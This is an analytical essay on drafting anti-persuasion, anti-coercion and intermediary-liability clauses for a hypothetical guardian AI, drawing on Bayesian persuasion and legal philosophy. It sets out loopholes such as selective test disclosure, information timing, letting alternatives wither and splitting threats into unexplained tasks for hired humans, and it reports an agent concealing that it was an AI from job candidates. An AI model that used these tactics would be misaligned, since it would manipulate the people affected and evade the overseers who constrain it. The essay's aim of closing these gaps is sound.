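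The same figures apply to the 60 laboratories that plan to run the experiment. Suppose each director estimates a 30 per cent chance that her own set-up is dangerous, that these estimates are right on average, and that she will stop if her estimate reaches 50 per cent. If the guardian says nothing, nobody stops. If it finds out which set-ups are dangerous and tells everyone, an average of 18 directors stop (60 × 0.3).

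The guardian can stop more of them with a cruder test. The test shows red for every dangerous set-up, and also for a share q of the safe ones. The guardian publishes q, tests each laboratory once and reports the result honestly. By Bayes's rule, a director who gets a red result should put the danger at

P(dangerous | red) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the guardian sets q at 3/7. The share of laboratories that get a red result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and 60 × 0.6 = 36 directors stop.

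No other honest test could stop more. A test may move rational directors' estimates up or down, but they must average 30 per cent. If a share s of the directors end up at 50 per cent or higher, the average is at least 0.5s, so s cannot exceed 0.6.

| Report | Dangerous experiments stopped | Safe experiments stopped | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 42 | 18 |
| Full disclosure | 18 of 18 | 0 of 42 | 0 |
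| Designed test | 18 of 18 | 18 of 42 | 18 |

A director who stops at 50 per cent must think running a dangerous experiment is as bad as giving up a safe one. By that standard, the designed test benefits only the guardian, because the directors still make 18 wrong decisions, as many as they would if the guardian stayed silent.

This partly supports each view. If the directors reason perfectly and know how the test works, the limit of 36 holds however intelligent the guardian is, so greater ability alone is not enough to get whatever outcome it wants. But by varying the test, the guardian could still choose any average from 0 to 36, without saying anything false and without any director making a reasoning error.

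### Withholding and timing

Real directors may not know how a report was produced, in which case the guardian can exceed 36. Suppose it has 20 independent tests, each of which catches every dangerous set-up and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. It runs all 20 on each laboratory and, if any test shows a problem, sends the director only that result. The chance that a safe set-up fails at least one test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so about 27 of the 42 safe laboratories get a true report of a failed test.

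A director who thinks the guardian ran only one test puts the probability of danger at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90 per cent, and stops. In all, 45 laboratories stop, including the 18 dangerous ones. A director who knows about all 20 tests gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64), or about 40 per cent, and goes ahead. If every director knew, no laboratory would stop because of the report, including the 18 that should.

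Suspicion can hurt a persuader. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal only the convenient results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to use them, the sender does worse than if it could bind itself to the public test alone. Directors would be very unsure how many extra tests a guardian could run. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that under certain conditions a sender who withholds results can still do as well as an honest one, even when the receiver knows about the withholding. One condition is that the receiver has an available response that the sender likes no better than the outcomes it is aiming for.

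A guardian can influence a decision through the timing of true information, even if it eventually releases all of it. Suppose a director is deciding whether to run an experiment. One true report would raise her estimate of the danger from 30 to 55 per cent, and another would then lower it to 20. The guardian publishes the first the day before she decides and the second a week later. By the time she has seen both, she has already cancelled an experiment that she would have run with the full information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate policy for situations that change over time. The sender stays silent until the receiver's belief reaches a certain level, then releases information at random to prolong the behaviour it wants.

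### A duty of full disclosure

A duty to publish everything it knows, as soon as it knows it, would stop the guardian from hiding 19 tests or holding back a report for a week. But the duty alone would not change the result of the designed test, because there the guardian already publishes everything it knows and has avoided finding out which of the 36 set-ups with red results are safe. Drafters would have to add a duty to use the most informative test available, or let the directors choose the test. In the example, the two duties together reduce the number who stop from 36 to 18.

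In practice, a guardian might know a million relevant facts about one laboratory, and whichever it put first would have the most influence. AI now persuades largely by making many claims, so requiring a guardian to say everything could make it more persuasive. A guardian also exists to keep some facts from spreading, such as how to make a virus more lethal.

It might work better to give an independent adviser the same evidence and the job of telling directors what the guardian left out. The successful corrections in the conspiracy experiments are encouraging, but the correcting AI in those experiments was about as capable as the one it corrected. An adviser about as capable as a guardian would also need oversight.

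### Evidence about more persuasive systems

No result from today's models can show what a guardian could do, but researchers could look for trends as models improve. The most useful experiment would have a series of increasingly capable models argue for both true and false conclusions, using only true statements. Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o was about 40 per cent as persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories as when it debunked them. If that figure stays low in much more capable models, the facts limit what an honest persuader can achieve, as the reasons view requires. If it approaches 100 per cent, a capable enough persuader can convince people of either conclusion with true statements alone, and a ban on lies would protect them very little.

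Researchers could also have a neutral source show participants everything relevant that the AI knew but left out, then count how many changed their minds back. In the example of the designed test, 18 of the 36 directors would change back. A rate near zero would suggest that the AI had led people roughly where full information would have taken them. Even then, someone who thinks that unused power over people is enough to make them unfree could still doubt that the participants were free.

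It would also help to know whether persuasion has a ceiling. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models trained with ten times the computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and they note that some theories of communication predict hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. But differences in later training mattered more, so the small gain from computing power is weak evidence of a ceiling.

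The contest at human speed could serve as an early warning. An AI limited to about 50 words every 90 seconds currently ties with coached champions. If a later model clearly beat them under the same limits, it couldn't be winning by saying more. It would be winning because it was better at choosing what to say to each person, which is the kind of gap the comparison with a child describes.

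## When offers, threats and arranged incentives amount to coercion

A guardian that fails to persuade a director can still change the consequences of her decision. It can pay her to drop the experiment, punish her for running it, or quietly make the experiment more expensive. Drafters who ban coercion have to decide which of these acts the ban covers. Most people would call the punishment coercion and the payment a bargain, but a payment can exploit someone desperate, and a price rise can hurt as much as a fine.

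### Nozick and the expected course of events

The modern debate starts with Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing something if P credibly tells Q that he will make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and Q refrains partly to avoid that consequence.

Threats and offers can take the same form. A robber and a company with a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life". Nozick tells them apart by comparing the proposal with the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she would be in that course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave her better off. The robber is making a threat because a passer-by normally keeps both her money and her life. The company is making an offer because the patient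 would have had no drug without it.

In Nozick's best-known case, an owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, because refusing only brings the usual beating, but a threat compared with what the owner morally owes him. When the two comparisons conflict, Nozick uses the course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. In another case, a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 demands that the addict beat somebody up instead of paying. Morally, the supplier should sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick again counts the proposal as a threat.

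A guardian could easily evade a clause that defined threats only by what people expect. It could cut a laboratory's power every Friday for a year, then propose to leave it on if the director postpones her experiment. Because she would expect the cuts by then, the proposal would count as an offer under the clause rather than a threat.

The guardian could also fall outside Nozick's account of coercion by announcing nothing, since the account requires the coercer to communicate with the person coerced. If it adds a surcharge to equipment that the experiment needs, the director sees only a higher price. Nozick briefly considers people who arrange bad consequences in advance, and *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his essay, suggests that whether this counts as coercion depends largely on whether they did so to deter.

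Motive also separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer says that he will close his business if the workers elect a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, but warning them if he would close anyway and says so only to inform them. It is disputed which he is doing if he would close anyway but says so to sway the vote. A guardian that truthfully told directors which services it would withdraw from reckless laboratories might be doing the same, and an inspector would have to find out what it would have done if no directors had heard the statement.

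### Rights, blocked exits and adequate options

According to Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Moral accounts like this one work best where the same penalty can be proper or improper. In an example from Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces his employee, but one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not.

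Somebody therefore has to decide what a guardian owes the laboratories. Nobody knows whether a director has a right to computing time that the guardian has always given away. The account also seems to imply that a justified threat is never coercive. Yet, as Kiener notes, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" appears to coerce the gunman, even though the threat is legitimate. A guardian convinced that the experiment is dangerous could argue that its threats are equally legitimate and therefore not coercive.

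Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, wanted an account of coercion that does not depend on who has wronged whom. In his main example, A kidnaps Q, abandons him on an island and offers him a terrible job in A's factory. B, who owns the island's other factory and had no part in the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Both make genuine offers, since Q would otherwise starve. Zimmerman holds that both exploit Q but only A coerces him, because A actively prevents him from being somewhere better. The better alternative must also be feasible, or every disappointing offer would count as coercion.

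Zimmerman's test suits cases in which the proposer created the need he offers to relieve. Someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to the sick at an outrageous price coerces them, but someone left with the only stock after an accident merely exploits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be largely verbal, since the proposer coerces by blocking the other person's way out, not by making the offer. Drafters can therefore ban the blocking directly.

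Some proposals combine a threat with an offer. The philosopher Hillel Steiner called these "throffers", prompted by the line in *The Godfather* about an offer a man can't refuse. On Steiner's account, the type of proposal depends on how complying and refusing compare with what would have happened without it. In an offer, complying would leave the recipient better off and refusing would change nothing. In a threat, both would leave the recipient worse off, refusing more so. In a throffer, complying would leave the recipient better off and refusing would leave them worse off, as in "Postpone and I will double your computing time; refuse and you will lose it." The idea is useful for assessing guardian AI because a guardian could answer any complaint about the threat by pointing to the offer.

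Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, found a flaw in these formulas. If somebody says "take my handful of beans for your cow, or I will kill you", the owner would rather have received neither the offer nor the threat, so the formulas classify the proposal as a plain threat even though it includes a payment. Stevens instead compares how appealing each action is with and without the proposal. He acknowledges that his own test awkwardly treats a monopolist who merely raises a price as making a throffer, a combined threat and offer. A guardian that controlled the only suitable equipment would raise this problem every time it changed a fee.

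Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, and a woman on an island with an animal that hunts her constantly, so that her every choice is about staying alive. Neither leads an autonomous life, though nobody has made either of them an offer or a threat. Raz's requirement therefore applies to a guardian that never threatens or bargains but leaves each laboratory with one worthwhile project and a dozen trivial ones. It gives less protection to a director who has many good options and loses only the experiment she cares about most.

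### Paying 60 laboratories or penalizing them

Suppose that the 60 laboratories planning to run the experiment value it at different amounts, spread evenly from 0 to 60 units of money. If the guardian pays 30 to any laboratory that drops the experiment, those that value it at less than 30 accept. About 30 stop, and the guardian spends 30 × 30 = 900. If it threatens a penalty of 30 for going ahead, the same 30 stop, and the guardian spends nothing on them because it has nobody to punish among those who comply. (Punishing the others may cost something, though a fine would bring money in.)

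| Proposal | Laboratories that stop | Payments by the guardian | Total gain or loss to the 60 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for stopping | 30 | 900 | Gain of 450 |
| Penalty of 30 for going ahead | 30 | 0 | Loss of 1,350 |
| Both | 60 | 1,800 | 0 |

The last column is the best argument for banning threats, because a laboratory is 30 better off with the payment than with the penalty, whatever it decides. With the payment, laboratories that stop receive 30 each for giving up something worth 15 to them on average, and the rest lose nothing. With the penalty, those that stop lose 15 on average and those that go ahead lose 30.

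The reverse is true for the guardian. Paying x to each laboratory that stops, for x up to 60, stops x laboratories and costs x² in total, so stopping all 60 costs 3,600. Threatening a penalty of 60 also stops them all, and if everyone believes the threat, it costs the guardian nothing because it never has to be carried out.

A ban on threats therefore leaves the guardian with the more expensive method, and how much that restrains it depends on its wealth. Let w be the amount it would be willing to pay to stop one experiment. A payment of x leaves it with a net benefit of

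wx − x²,

which is largest when x = w/2. If w is 20, the guardian pays 10 and stops 10 laboratories. If w is 120, it pays 60 and stops them all. The more money a guardian has, the less it misses any of it and the higher w is likely to be. A poor guardian under this ban mostly leaves people alone, while a rich one buys what it would otherwise have taken by threats.

Payments have a practical weakness, because the 40 laboratories that never meant to run the experiment can pretend that they did. If the guardian cannot tell, it pays 70 laboratories instead of 30, at a cost of 2,100. A guardian that knew the directors well could pay each laboratory barely more than the experiment was worth to it. This would stop all 60 laboratories that meant to run the experiment for about 1,800, but leave them with almost none of the gain from the bargain. Zimmerman would call that exploitation at worst, provided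 the guardian had not caused the laboratories' weak position.

### Letting alternatives wither

The guardian can cut its costs further by making the experiment less attractive before it offers any money. Suppose it runs an exchange through which laboratories share materials, and then stops maintaining it. When the exchange fails, the experiment becomes worth 20 less to every laboratory. Twenty laboratories give up the experiment, and the other 40 now value it at between 0 and 40. A year later, the guardian offers each remaining laboratory 30 to drop the experiment, and 30 laboratories accept. It has stopped 50 experiments for 900, when payments alone would have cost 2,500.

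A director originally valued the experiment at 45. After the exchange failed, it was worth 25 to her, so she welcomes the payment of 30 and may well thank the guardian for it. But she is still 15 worse off than she was before the exchange failed.

The guardian never made a threat. Judged against the expected course of events, its offer was generous, because after a year nobody expected the exchange to return. On Wertheimer's account, whether the offer was coercive depends on whether the laboratories had a right to the exchange. Zimmerman distinguishes preventing someone from reaching a better position from merely not giving her what she needs to reach it. If the guardian only stopped paying for repairs, it may have just withheld what the laboratories needed, but if it also discouraged another operator from taking over, it prevented them from reaching a better position.

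Zimmerman thinks intention sometimes matters too. He compares a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it and later offers a plea bargain with one who brings a weak charge to frighten the defendant into a bargain. He considers only the second prosecutor's offer coercive. By analogy, a guardian that closed the exchange to save money would differ from one that closed it for leverage, although the directors would see the same result.

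### Highway money and Medicaid

American constitutional law draws a similar line for federal grants to states. Congress cannot order states to enact its policies, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them. In the same way, a guardian AI barred from coercion could still pay people to do what it wants.

*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a 1984 law that withheld some federal highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer (Dinan, *South Dakota v. Dole*). The US Supreme Court accepted that a financial inducement could be strong enough to turn pressure into compulsion, but found that this one was not. The state stood to lose only 5 per cent of its money under certain highway programmes, a loss that SCOTUSblog's *Major limits on the Congress's powers* puts at less than half of 1 per cent of the state's budget.

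For the next 25 years, the limit seemed to have no practical effect. According to Baker (2013), the Court had never struck down an offer of federal funds as coercive before *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). That case concerned the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states run with federal help. Chief Justice John Roberts called the terms "a gun to the head" because a state that refused the expansion risked losing its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money.

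The National Constitution Center identifies three reasons in his opinion:

- The sum was enormous, since federal Medicaid funding made up some 10 to 20 per cent of the average state's revenues.
- The expansion transformed a programme for particular groups, such as poor families with children, into a general guarantee for people on low incomes.
- States could not have foreseen this condition when they joined Medicaid decades earlier.

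The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out that Roberts declined to say where below 10 per cent of a state's budget the line falls. The two cases therefore leave the range between half of 1 per cent, which was permitted, and 10 per cent, which was not, unsettled, and a guardian could look for the highest safe figure within it. The reasoning about foresight may be more useful to drafters, because it suggests a rule that the guardian may not attach new conditions to support on which people already depend. An inspector could check that from the terms of the support.

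In its remedy, the Court stopped the government from withdrawing the existing funds but let it go on offering the new ones. By 2025, 40 states had accepted the expansion, with the federal government paying 90 per cent of its cost. The offer alone achieved most of what the threat was meant to, though it took more than a decade and left ten states still free to refuse.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who disagreed with Roberts on this point, noted that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered states a new programme that included the expansion. That would have been very hard politically, but a guardian that needs no votes could let the old support lapse and offer a replacement on its own terms.

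### Three wordings for the clause

Drafters could ban threats, offers that nobody could reasonably refuse, or any worsening of people's alternatives.

| What the guardian does | Ban on threats | Ban on offers nobody could reasonably refuse | Ban on worsening alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a penalty of 30 for running the experiment | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Pays 30 to any laboratory that drops the experiment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
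| Closes the exchange, then offers 30 a year later | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Lets the exchange fail, then offers 30 a year later | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Rescues a bankrupt laboratory on condition that it drops the experiment | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

A ban on threats is the easiest to check, but it misses everything the guardian arranges without announcing it, including surcharges and failed exchanges.

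The ban on irresistible offers addresses cases like the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for the treatment a woman's child needs to survive only if she has sex with him. Feinberg considers this coercive even though the millionaire did not cause the illness. But the same ban would forbid the guardian to rescue the bankrupt laboratory, which would then close. Better terms are harder to refuse, so the guardian could comply by making its offers worse. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary payments, which a director can reasonably refuse but usually accepts.

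A ban on worsening people's alternatives covers most threats and stops the guardian from deliberately shutting the exchange to apply pressure, but it doesn't deal well with neglect. If letting the exchange fail counts as worsening, the guardian can never end a service people rely on. Otherwise, it can stop repairing anything it wants to see disappear. The ban is also very broad, since a guardian that publishes a cheap, safe substitute for the experiment leaves every laboratory that hoped to sell the experiment's results worse off. Drafters would have to define the baseline for "worse", and people's alternatives change for many reasons unrelated to the guardian.

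A clause that banned both threats and worsening people's alternatives would cover more than either ban alone, but a guardian rich enough to pay each laboratory 60 could still stop every experiment. No director would be worse off, and each could have said no. The losses would fall on people outside the bargain, such as patients the experiments might have helped.

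## Whether the guardian is responsible for what people do at its prompting

A guardian that may not threaten a director can look for someone else to threaten her. The clause binds only the guardian, so it covers another person's threat only if that threat counts as the guardian's own act. Criminal courts have decided this question about human offenders for centuries, and their rules are the most detailed available. International lawyers ask the same question about states that act through armed groups.

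Suppose that four people each threaten a director who plans to run the risky experiment:

- A funder reads an audit that the guardian has forged. She believes that the laboratory concealed a death, and tells the director to drop the experiment or lose her grant.
- An inspector takes money from the guardian to threaten the laboratory with closure over a fault that he knows doesn't exist.
- A campaigner reads true evidence from the guardian, finds it convincing, and warns the director that his supporters will boycott her suppliers unless she stops.
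- An official who has approved the guardian's last 300 recommendations signs the next one without reading it. It is a letter that threatens the laboratory's licence.

The guardian predicted all four threats and wanted them, and each would break its clause if the guardian had made the threat itself.

### Unwitting agents

Under the common law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if she had committed it herself. The textbook example is a person who unknowingly delivers poison. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although she had never asked the child to do anything.

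The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, includes the same rule in section 2.06(2)(a). A person is accountable for someone else's conduct if she has the state of mind that the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct. The treatise chapter *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* calls this an accepted principle, and the Hawaii Revised Statutes follow the rule closely.

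The deceived funder fits this rule best, but "innocent" needs defining. The guardian's clause doesn't apply to humans, so in one sense all four intermediaries are innocent of breaching it. Drafters would instead have to ask whether each would be innocent if the clause did apply to them. The funder knows she is making a threat but doesn't know that her grounds for it are false, so she is clearly innocent only if the clause bans *unjustified* threats.

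German law avoids part of this difficulty. Section 25(1) of the Criminal Code, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*, makes anyone who commits an offence "himself or through another" liable as a principal, and the other person need not be innocent. In the Cat King case of 1988, a man and a woman convinced a gullible policeman that an evil being would destroy millions of people unless he killed a certain woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. The Federal Court of Justice held the policeman responsible for attempted murder, because he could have realized that killing one person to save millions was still wrong. It also held the two deceivers liable as principals who had acted through him. A guardian that invented a catastrophe to frighten the funder into acting would be doing much the same, and under this approach both she and the guardian could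 be fully responsible for the threat.

### Control through an organization

The German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin went further in 1963, soon after the trial of Adolf Eichmann. He argued that a person who controls an organized power apparatus can commit crimes through subordinates who are neither deceived nor forced and are fully responsible themselves. The leader must have the power to give orders, the organization must operate outside the law, and the subordinates must be replaceable, so that if one refuses, another will carry out the order. On this theory, the leader controls the crime because he can rely on the organization to carry it out, whichever subordinate acts.

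In 1994, the Federal Court of Justice applied a version of the theory to three members of East Germany's National Defence Council over the killing of people who had tried to cross the border. The trial court had convicted them as instigators or helpers. The higher court convicted them as principals, even though the border guards were also guilty. It asked whether a leader exploits an organization in which his contribution triggers regular procedures, and it suggested that the idea could apply to businesses. Roxin objected to applying it to businesses because a superior in a law-abiding company cannot count on employees to carry out a criminal order.

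Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*. In 2008, the court's judges relied on Roxin's idea when they sent Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, to trial over a massacre in the village of Bogoro. In 2014, the trial judges accepted that a leader could commit crimes through an organization, but did not find enough proof that Katanga had that sort of control over his militia. A majority convicted him as an accessory instead.

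Two of the court's judges have criticized the theory. In a 2012 opinion in the case of Mathieu Ngudjolo, Katanga's former co-accused, Christine Van den Wyngaert pointed out that the treaty refers to another *person*, not an organization. She argued that the theory neglects the personal relationship between the leader and whoever commits the crime. In the *Lubanga* case the same year, Adrian Fulford objected to a related test for people who commit a crime jointly, because it makes judges speculate about whether the crime would have happened without the accused. An inspector enforcing an effect-based clause would have to speculate in the same way. The court's appeal judges have nevertheless accepted that control over a crime can make someone a principal.

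Of the intermediaries, the official who signs without reading most resembles Roxin's subordinates, since his successor would probably sign too if he resigned. But Roxin's conditions exclude a licensing office because it is a lawful body. The guardian also only makes recommendations, whereas the defendants in these cases gave orders. The German court's looser test, based on setting off regular procedures, is closer to what the guardian does.

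### Free and informed adults

The opposing principle comes from *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. The lower court had asked when it is right to convict a supplier of manslaughter if the customer freely takes the drug and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never," as quoted in a later Court of Appeal judgment.

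The Lords reasoned that criminal law generally assumes free will. Informed adults of sound mind decide for themselves how to act, so Bosque's act was his own and Kennedy had not caused it. The Lords listed exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. The funder's case falls under deception, but the inspector's and the campaigner's fall under none of the exceptions. A guardian could avoid them all by choosing stable, intelligent adults and telling them the truth. Under this principle, the better informed its recruits are, the less likely the guardian is to be held responsible, which is the opposite of what most drafters would want.

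Some doubt that the principle is secure. Cherkassky, a law lecturer, finds that English courts applied causation inconsistently in *Kennedy* and two other cases about deaths that followed a fairly minor unlawful act. People who think a far more capable mind can talk anyone into anything would also question whether the campaigner acted freely.

More basically, *Kennedy* protects the idea that adults are responsible for what they do, but the campaigner's responsibility for his boycott doesn't clear the guardian. The German courts punished both the policeman and his deceivers, and both the guards and their leaders. A court has reason to be careful before it adds a second culprit, since that person may go to prison, but nobody goes to prison when an inspector finds that a guardian broke its clause.

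### Encouraging and procuring

Criminal law closes much of the gap with separate rules for accomplices. In England, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence can face the same penalty as the person who commits it. An accomplice doesn't have to cause the offence in *Kennedy*'s sense, so the other person's free choice is no defence. The guardian procured the inspector's threat, and a bribed inspector commits an offence, so the guardian would be an accomplice.

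Procuring can cover influence that the other person never notices. In a 1975 case, the Court of Appeal held that someone who secretly adds alcohol to a friend's drink, knowing that the friend is about to drive, can be guilty of procuring the drink-driving offence. The court reasoned that to procure something is to produce it by endeavour. A guardian that ticked a box on a form, knowing that an official would overlook the tick and issue an unlawful order, would be in a similar position.

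Under these rules, a person can normally be an accomplice only to an offence. Kennedy could not be an accomplice to Bosque's injection, because injecting oneself was not a crime. Most boycotts are also lawful, so the guardian is not an accomplice to the campaigner's boycott. England has had a separate offence of encouraging or assisting crime since 2008. It applies even if the other person does nothing, but what the guardian encourages must still be a crime.

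| Rule | Deceived funder | Paid inspector | Convinced campaigner | Official who signs by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | Guardian's act, if her false grounds matter | His own act | His own act | Guardian's act only if he didn't know what he was signing |
| Control through an organization | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the guardian commands a body of replaceable inspectors | Doesn't apply | Possible on the German court's test, not on Roxin's |
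| *Kennedy* | Exception for deception | His own act | His own act | His own act, unless he was mistaken about the letter |
| Encouraging or procuring | Only if her threat is an offence | Guardian is an accomplice | No offence to encourage | Only if the letter is unlawful |

Drafters could deal with the campaigner by adding, "The guardian shall not encourage or procure any act that it may not do itself." The boycott would then count against the guardian, whether or not it was lawful for the campaigner. The clause would also make the guardian hesitate to give true evidence to anyone with strong feelings and a large following.

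How much it would hesitate depends on the state of mind the rule requires. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice must have the *purpose* of promoting or facilitating the offence, and UNODC's *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity* reproduces a version of that wording from the Marshall Islands. Washington State requires only *knowledge* that the help will promote or facilitate a crime, according to Code Publishing's *Liability for conduct of another*. If a guardian sent the campaigner its evidence to warn the public, and foresaw the boycott but regretted it, it would break Washington's rule but not the Model Penal Code's.

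### What replaces the guilty mind

Nearly all these doctrines require the person who prompted the act to intend or know something, and it is disputed whether an AI can do either. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law need not settle this. They propose that in high-stakes settings, such as government, AI agents should have legal duties of their own, and that developers should have to design them to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they serve want otherwise. An agent could have duties without having rights or being a legal person. They write that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

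Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for actors of this kind in existing law, including Spanish law, but doubts that developers can make compliance last, because an AI might obey only while inspectors are watching.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several substitutes for the guilty mind, which courts could combine.

Courts could infer an AI's knowledge and intentions from outward signs, as they already do with people. One possible rule is that an AI "knows" whatever information it received while working. Under this rule, a guardian that reads almost everything would count as knowing almost everything. Its instructions and training are also evidence of what it intends, and this evidence would be unusually good because its designers would have a record of its goal. If its score rises when a laboratory gives up an experiment, and it could predict the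 funder's threat, a court could presume that it intended the threat.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a court could read this much as it would a defendant's diary. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the absence of a guilty thought proves little. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will eventually show whether the model foresaw a result and treated it as a reason to act.

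Courts could also drop the mental element and look only at the act. An AI would then break a rule against deceptive business practices by making a false statement to obtain property, whatever it believed. This test works well for lies but badly when the guardian acts through other people. Sending an accident report to a campaigner is the same act whether the guardian wants a boycott or better-informed citizens, and if courts ignore its purpose, little connects the guardian to a boycott that follows.

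A milder version would blame the AI if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. No person has a guardian's abilities, so a jury could only guess what such a person would expect, and would need another AI to advise it.

A guardian that followed human law would have to follow the law on accomplices, so it couldn't bribe the inspector even if its clause never mentioned intermediaries. It could still recruit the campaigner, because neither of them would be doing anything illegal.

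### AI agents that hire people

AI agents already direct people, though humans usually remain close by. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small office shop, and Andon's staff restocked it at the model's request for an hourly fee. In April 2026, Andon gave another Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 to open a real shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon formally employs. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* adds that Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them.

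In August, one of the workers lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. But according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, and Andon told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The dismissal was the humans' act by any of the legal tests above. It would be harder to say the same of Luna's next 300 recommendations if they approved those without reading them.

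Staff don't always defer. At a café in Stockholm run by Mona, another of Andon's agents, the baristas told Mona that they had no stove to cook the 120 eggs it had ordered. When it suggested using the oven, they said the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports that they set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's stranger purchases. People catch mistakes like these easily, but a guardian's mistakes would be rarer and much less obvious, and its staff would get out of the habit of looking for them.

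RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise paid tasks for people. More than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks, according to the platform's own figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from February and traced 99 to channels meant for software. The platform labelled all 99 as coming from a human. Workers could see the task but not its purpose, and could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine was hiring them. Some listings asked for help with fraud or impersonation, and the median price across all listings was $25 per worker.

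Listings posted through a software channel are weak evidence that AI agents recruit people for their own ends, since a person can use such a channel too. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 listings from May, nearly all on RentAHuman, and found that only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot. Nobody outside the platform can verify the labels. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

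The marketplace listings show how little an employer has to explain. One offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. It gave no reason, and somebody did it. A guardian could split a threat into similarly unexplained tasks. One worker photographs the director's house, another prints the picture, and a third delivers it to her in a plain envelope. All three are innocent agents, so the threat is the guardian's. But an inspector who checked the tasks one at a time would find nothing wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, concludes that filters for such marketplaces must consider how harmless-looking steps combine. It lists liability for an agent's unlawful instructions as an open question.

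The marketplace's workers are also replaceable, as in Roxin's theory. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, and an employer who is refused by one worker can hire the next applicant. But these workers belong to no organization and obey no orders, so a court would have to extend the theory considerably to hold their employer responsible.

### "Do", "cause" and "knowingly bring about"

A clause could read "shall not coerce", "shall not cause anyone to be coerced" or "shall not knowingly bring about coercion". The table adds a fifth intermediary, a stranger who reads an accident report the guardian published and then threatens the director on his own initiative.

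| Wording | Funder | Inspector | Campaigner | Official | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shall not coerce | Breach, by innocent agency | No breach | No breach | Doubtful | No breach |
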